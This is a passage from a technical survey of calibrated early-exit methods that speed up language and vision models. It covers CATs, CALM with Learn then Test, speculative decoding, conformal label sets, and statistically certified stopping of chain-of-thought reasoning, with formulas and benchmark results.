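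Someone who has labels and cares mainly about accuracy can control the loss of accuracy directly. *Fast yet Safe* defines the performance gap risk as G's average loss on the true labels minus F's. With error rate as the loss, the gap for IMDB at a 10% tolerance is 3.2 points. This is smaller than the 5.6% disagreement rate because G is right in some of the cases where it disagrees with F. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, limiting the gap to 5% on average let four image classifiers skip about 61% of their layers, with only 100 calibration images. The limit is still relative to F, so if F is right on 60% of inputs, a gap of 5 points allows G to be right on 55%.

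## From classification to generated text and reasoning

CATs returns one label or one number per input. A model that generates text runs its layers again for every token, so stopping early could save far more computation, but CATs does not apply directly to text generation.

One obstacle is that each token depends on the tokens before it, so a changed word early in a summary can change everything after it. Even if early exits changed each token independently, with a probability of 5%, an 82-token summary would match the full model's word for word only about 1.5% of the time.

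Skipped layers also leave gaps in the computation. To compute layer 6 for a new token, a Transformer needs the layer-5 vectors of all the earlier tokens, and a token that exited at layer 3 has no layer-5 vector. This problem doesn't arise in classification, because the model is finished with the input once it exits.

Exact agreement is also often too strict a target for text. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a concert described as "wonderful and long" in one output and "long and wonderful" in another. The outputs differ word by word, but few users would mind.

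### An exit for every token

Schuster had moved to Google by then. The method in that paper, CALM, chooses an exit layer separately for each token. If a token exits at layer 3, CALM copies its layer-3 vector to every layer above, in place of the vectors it skipped computing.

To measure how much harm this copying does, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's, so that copying is the only source of error. On news summaries, an 8-layer model with this oracle scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The full model scored 38.32, so copying did very little harm even though the oracle used only 1.53 layers per token. With a good enough exit score, a model could therefore skip most of the decoder's layers.

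Each layer multiplies the earlier tokens' vectors by its own weights before using them. The score fell to 23.02 when the model copied the results of that multiplication from the exit layer instead of copying the vector itself.

CALM exits when a confidence score reaches a threshold set by λ. An early mistake affects more of the text than a late one, so the threshold can start higher and fall as the text grows. With λ = 0.8 and the summarization settings, it starts at 0.82 and falls towards 0.72.

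### A guarantee for the whole text

The CALM guarantee concerns the finished text. Let D be the difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance one minus their word overlap. The user chooses a tolerance δ for the average difference and an error level α, and CALM chooses λ so that

P(E[D] ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − α.

The expectation E is an average over prompts, and the probability P is over calibration sets. With α = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets give a threshold that meets the tolerance. This is stronger than the marginal guarantee of CATs, which averages over calibration sets and inputs together. But because the tolerance still applies to an average over prompts, a model could meet a tolerance of 0.25 by reproducing three texts out of four exactly and generating something completely different for the fourth.

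As with CATs, calibration needs only unlabelled prompts. A user with reference texts can instead score both the early-exit text and the full model's text against them, and limit how much worse the early-exit text scores.

The rank argument behind CATs doesn't work for generated text. It relies on a condition that, once true for an input, stays true as the threshold rises, but with generated text a stricter threshold can produce an output further from the full model's. CALM therefore uses Learn then Test, a 2021 framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and three others that treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test.

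The hypothesis for a threshold is that it is unsafe, meaning that its true average difference exceeds δ. Let Ê be the average difference measured on n calibration prompts. If Ê is below δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value

p = exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²),

which bounds the chance of measuring a difference this low if the threshold were unsafe. CALM tests thresholds from strict to loose, accepts each one with p ≤ α, and stops at the first failure. It uses the last threshold it accepted, or the full model if it accepted none.

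With δ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, a threshold passes if Ê is at most about 0.061. If the measured differences are 0.01 at λ = 0.95, 0.03 at 0.90, 0.055 at 0.85 and 0.07 at 0.80, the first three thresholds pass, the fourth fails with a p-value of about 0.17, and CALM uses 0.85. Tuning on the calibration set would also have accepted 0.80, because 0.07 is below the tolerance δ.

CALM can safely test many thresholds on the same data because it stops at the first failure. It can only end up with an unsafe threshold if it accepts the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most α, no matter how many thresholds follow.

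Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for small samples. With n = 100 and no measured difference, p is still 0.135, so every threshold fails and no token exits early. At least 150 prompts are needed for any threshold to pass. In practice, CALM uses the tighter Hoeffding–Bentkus bound.

### What CALM saved

Schuster and colleagues tested CALM on an 8-layer version of T5, a model in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. Only the decoder exits early. The table shows results at a tolerance of 0.25 for two confidence scores. One is the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities, and the other comes from a small classifier trained to predict agreement with the last layer. The speedups are estimates for the whole model, based on timings on a TPU, Google's AI chip.

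| Task | Softmax: layers per token | Softmax: speedup | Classifier: layers per token | Classifier: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 2.62 | 2.57× | 4.51 | 2.04× |
| Translation | 1.76 | 2.83× | 2.97 | 2.00× |
| Question answering | 1.03 | 1.88× | 1.37 | 1.11× |

At a stricter tolerance of 0.1, summarization needed 5.73 layers with the softmax score and ran 1.41 times as fast as the full model.

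In CALM, the softmax score used fewer layers than the learned score throughout, whereas in CATs the learned score did better. A likely reason is that CALM's classifier is a single linear layer that takes only the current vector as input. The consistency classifier in CATs also uses the softmax probabilities and the earlier heads' predictions.

In the summarization result above, the decoder used fewer layers but did about twice as much arithmetic per token as the full model's decoder, because it computed a softmax over the entire vocabulary after each layer. The model still ran faster because the next layer can start while the softmax is running. The extra arithmetic might matter more to someone paying for energy than to someone waiting for a summary.

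### Is Learn then Test too cautious?

*Fast yet Safe* argues that CALM could save more computation under the same guarantee. It proposes computing an upper confidence bound on the true loss at each threshold, then choosing the loosest threshold for which that bound and the bounds at all stricter thresholds are below the tolerance. This method assumes that later exits are better on average. Learn then Test doesn't need this assumption, but *Fast yet Safe* points out that an early-exit model is hardly worth building if the assumption is false.

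In a repeat of the CALM experiments on summarization and question answering, the upper-bound method saved more at every setting. The difference was especially large when the repeat used 100 calibration examples instead of the original 8,000 or so.

The gain may not come from the assumption itself. Both methods go from strict thresholds to loose ones and stop at the first failure, so with the same bound and the same list of thresholds they would make essentially the same choice. But their bounds differ, and *Fast yet Safe* also assigns a negative loss when the early-exit text is better than the full model's, while CALM assigns zero. A CALM user would therefore probably gain more from changing the bound and the loss than from changing the framework.

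### Exact agreement by speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also speeds up text generation, and it needs no tolerance. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the large model always picks its most probable token, the exact version keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model would not have picked and replaces that token, so the output is identical to the large model's. When the large model samples its tokens, a randomised acceptance rule preserves its output distribution.

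Speculative decoding still passes every token through all the layers of the large model. It saves time because the large model can check several tokens together faster than it can write them one by one, but it doesn't reduce the large model's arithmetic. If waiting time is the only concern, there is a strong case for an exact method like this one.

BiLD, one of the looser versions, accepts draft tokens as long as the two models' probabilities are close enough, so someone again has to set a threshold. *Fast yet Safe* calibrated this threshold on German-to-English translation with 500 examples, and the upper-bound method again saved more than Learn then Test.

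### Covering the true answer instead

Habib and Shihab's label sets are guaranteed to contain the *true* label with, say, 90% probability, rather than to agree with the full model. A set that contains only the full model's answer therefore counts as a failure when that answer is wrong.

Calibrating each exit separately does not guarantee the required coverage, because errors at different exits can add up, in the worst case to L × α for L exits with an error rate of α each. Scoring each label by its worst score at any layer so far, with one cutoff for all layers, avoids this problem. Labels can then only drop out as the model goes deeper, so every earlier set contains the last one, which has the required coverage. On four language tasks with two encoders, this method gave 90.1% coverage for a 90% target, while separate calibration gave 81.4%.

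The method fails on generated text. With DistilGPT2 and Pythia, two small language models, coverage stayed near 90%, but the average set held between 7,162 and 9,620 possible next tokens, and at most 0.52% of predictions exited early. Part of the reason is surely that the method targets the actual next word. Many different words can follow most sentences, so a set that reliably includes the actual one has to be large at any depth. The CALM oracle's 1.53 layers suggest that agreement with the full model is easier to achieve, although that result came from a different model and task.

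### Stopping a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and much of it is often unnecessary. Early exit here means ending the chain and having the model answer at once. This is in some ways closer to CATs than CALM is, because every token passes through all the layers, so no vectors are missing, and there is usually one final answer to compare. The possible exits are points in the chain instead of layers.

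*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which shares a co-author, Jaakkola, with CATs, uses the same target. A linear classifier on the model's last-layer vectors predicts whether the current answer matches the one the model would give with its full thinking budget, and Learn then Test sets the threshold for stopping. In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters first reached the right answer at step 38 of 48, where the classifier's score was 0.72. The score fell to 0.48 when the model began to recheck its work, then rose to 0.99 when it reached the same answer again at step 41.

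The guarantee bounds the classifier's average error at the stopping point, so it limits disagreement only indirectly. If the model stops only at scores of at least λ, each answer that would still have changed has an error of at least λ. The disagreement rate is therefore at most δ/λ, or about 11% for δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9.

Wu and colleagues calibrated their method on 450 difficult mathematics and science questions. On 50 held-out questions from the same collection, it cut thinking tokens by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. On three other benchmarks, the saving was at most 20%. A classifier they trained to predict correctness was overconfident because the model cannot answer some questions however long it thinks. With only 50 test questions, there is only weak evidence that the error rates meet their targets.

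*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) lets the model stop only at cue words such as "wait" and "hmm", where it tends to start rechecking. A small network estimates whether stopping at the cue would give a correct answer, and conformal prediction sets the threshold for stopping. At the 95% confidence setting on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, QwQ-32B wrote 22% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.8%. A much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, wrote 36% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.2%. Stopping early can raise accuracy because models sometimes abandon a right answer or reach the length limit before giving one.

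Akgül and colleagues state that at 95% confidence at least 95% of early exits are correct, but the formula in their paper doesn't imply this. The formula sets the threshold using only cues where stopping was right, so it ensures that the model stops at about 95% of safe cues but doesn't limit how often it stops at unsafe ones. A network that gave every cue the top score would meet this condition. The formula also implies that higher confidence leads to more exits, but in the experiments it led to fewer.

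The worked examples seem to follow a different rule, in which the model stops only once calibration has ruled out the label "unsafe". This rule could limit wrong exits at a single cue, much as CATs does by calibrating on inconsistent layers. But a chain can contain many cues (one example has 24), and each is another chance to stop too soon. The token savings were measured, but the confidence setting is best treated as a parameter to tune rather than a guarantee.

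### Losing only right answers

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, limit the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with full reasoning but incorrectly when it exits early. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not add to this share, though it would count as disagreement in CATs. The limit also caps the loss of accuracy.

One of their questions asks for Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and correctly answered 109. When interrupted, it wrongly answered 112 after 256 tokens and 119 after 384, but it answered 109 from 512 tokens onwards. A rule that stops at 512 tokens would therefore keep the correct answer and save about half the reasoning.

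Their learned rule interrupts the model at up to 14 points and uses the confidence and stability of its provisional answers to decide whether to stop. They compare it with a fixed token budget for every question, the counterpart of the static rule in the CATs experiments. They certify both with Learn then Test at a 5% limit. Over 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%.

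Individual results differ widely from the averages. With Qwen3-32B on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the learned rule saved 50.6% and the fixed budget 33.6%. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the learned rule saved 19.2% and the fixed budget 33.4%. The model gets many MMLU-Pro questions wrong anyway, and a fixed budget cuts all the long ones short without losing anything. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend certifying both kinds of rule on the operator's own questions and using whichever saves more.

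A linear classifier on hidden states, the same idea as in Wu and colleagues, saved 14.1% with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. A fixed budget saved about as much, while the rule based on provisional answers saved 25.2%. The test covered only one simple classifier on one model, so a better classifier might close the gap.

Replacing the exact binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality reduced the learned rule's average saving from 22.7% to 0.9%, so a loose bound can eliminate nearly all the benefit of early exit. The guarantee also did not hold when the task changed. When calibrated on one benchmark and used with the same model on another, the learned rule and the fixed budget each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. In the worst case, the fixed budget lost 50.8% of the questions.

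Most failures came from moving to a task that needs longer reasoning, such as from school arithmetic to competition problems. Recalibrating on the new task brought average losses back under 5% in all 44 cases. Recalibration needs at least 59 questions with known answers, because a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would have no losses on 58 questions slightly more than 5% of the time. With fewer than 59, no early-exit rule can pass the test, so the model reasons to the end.
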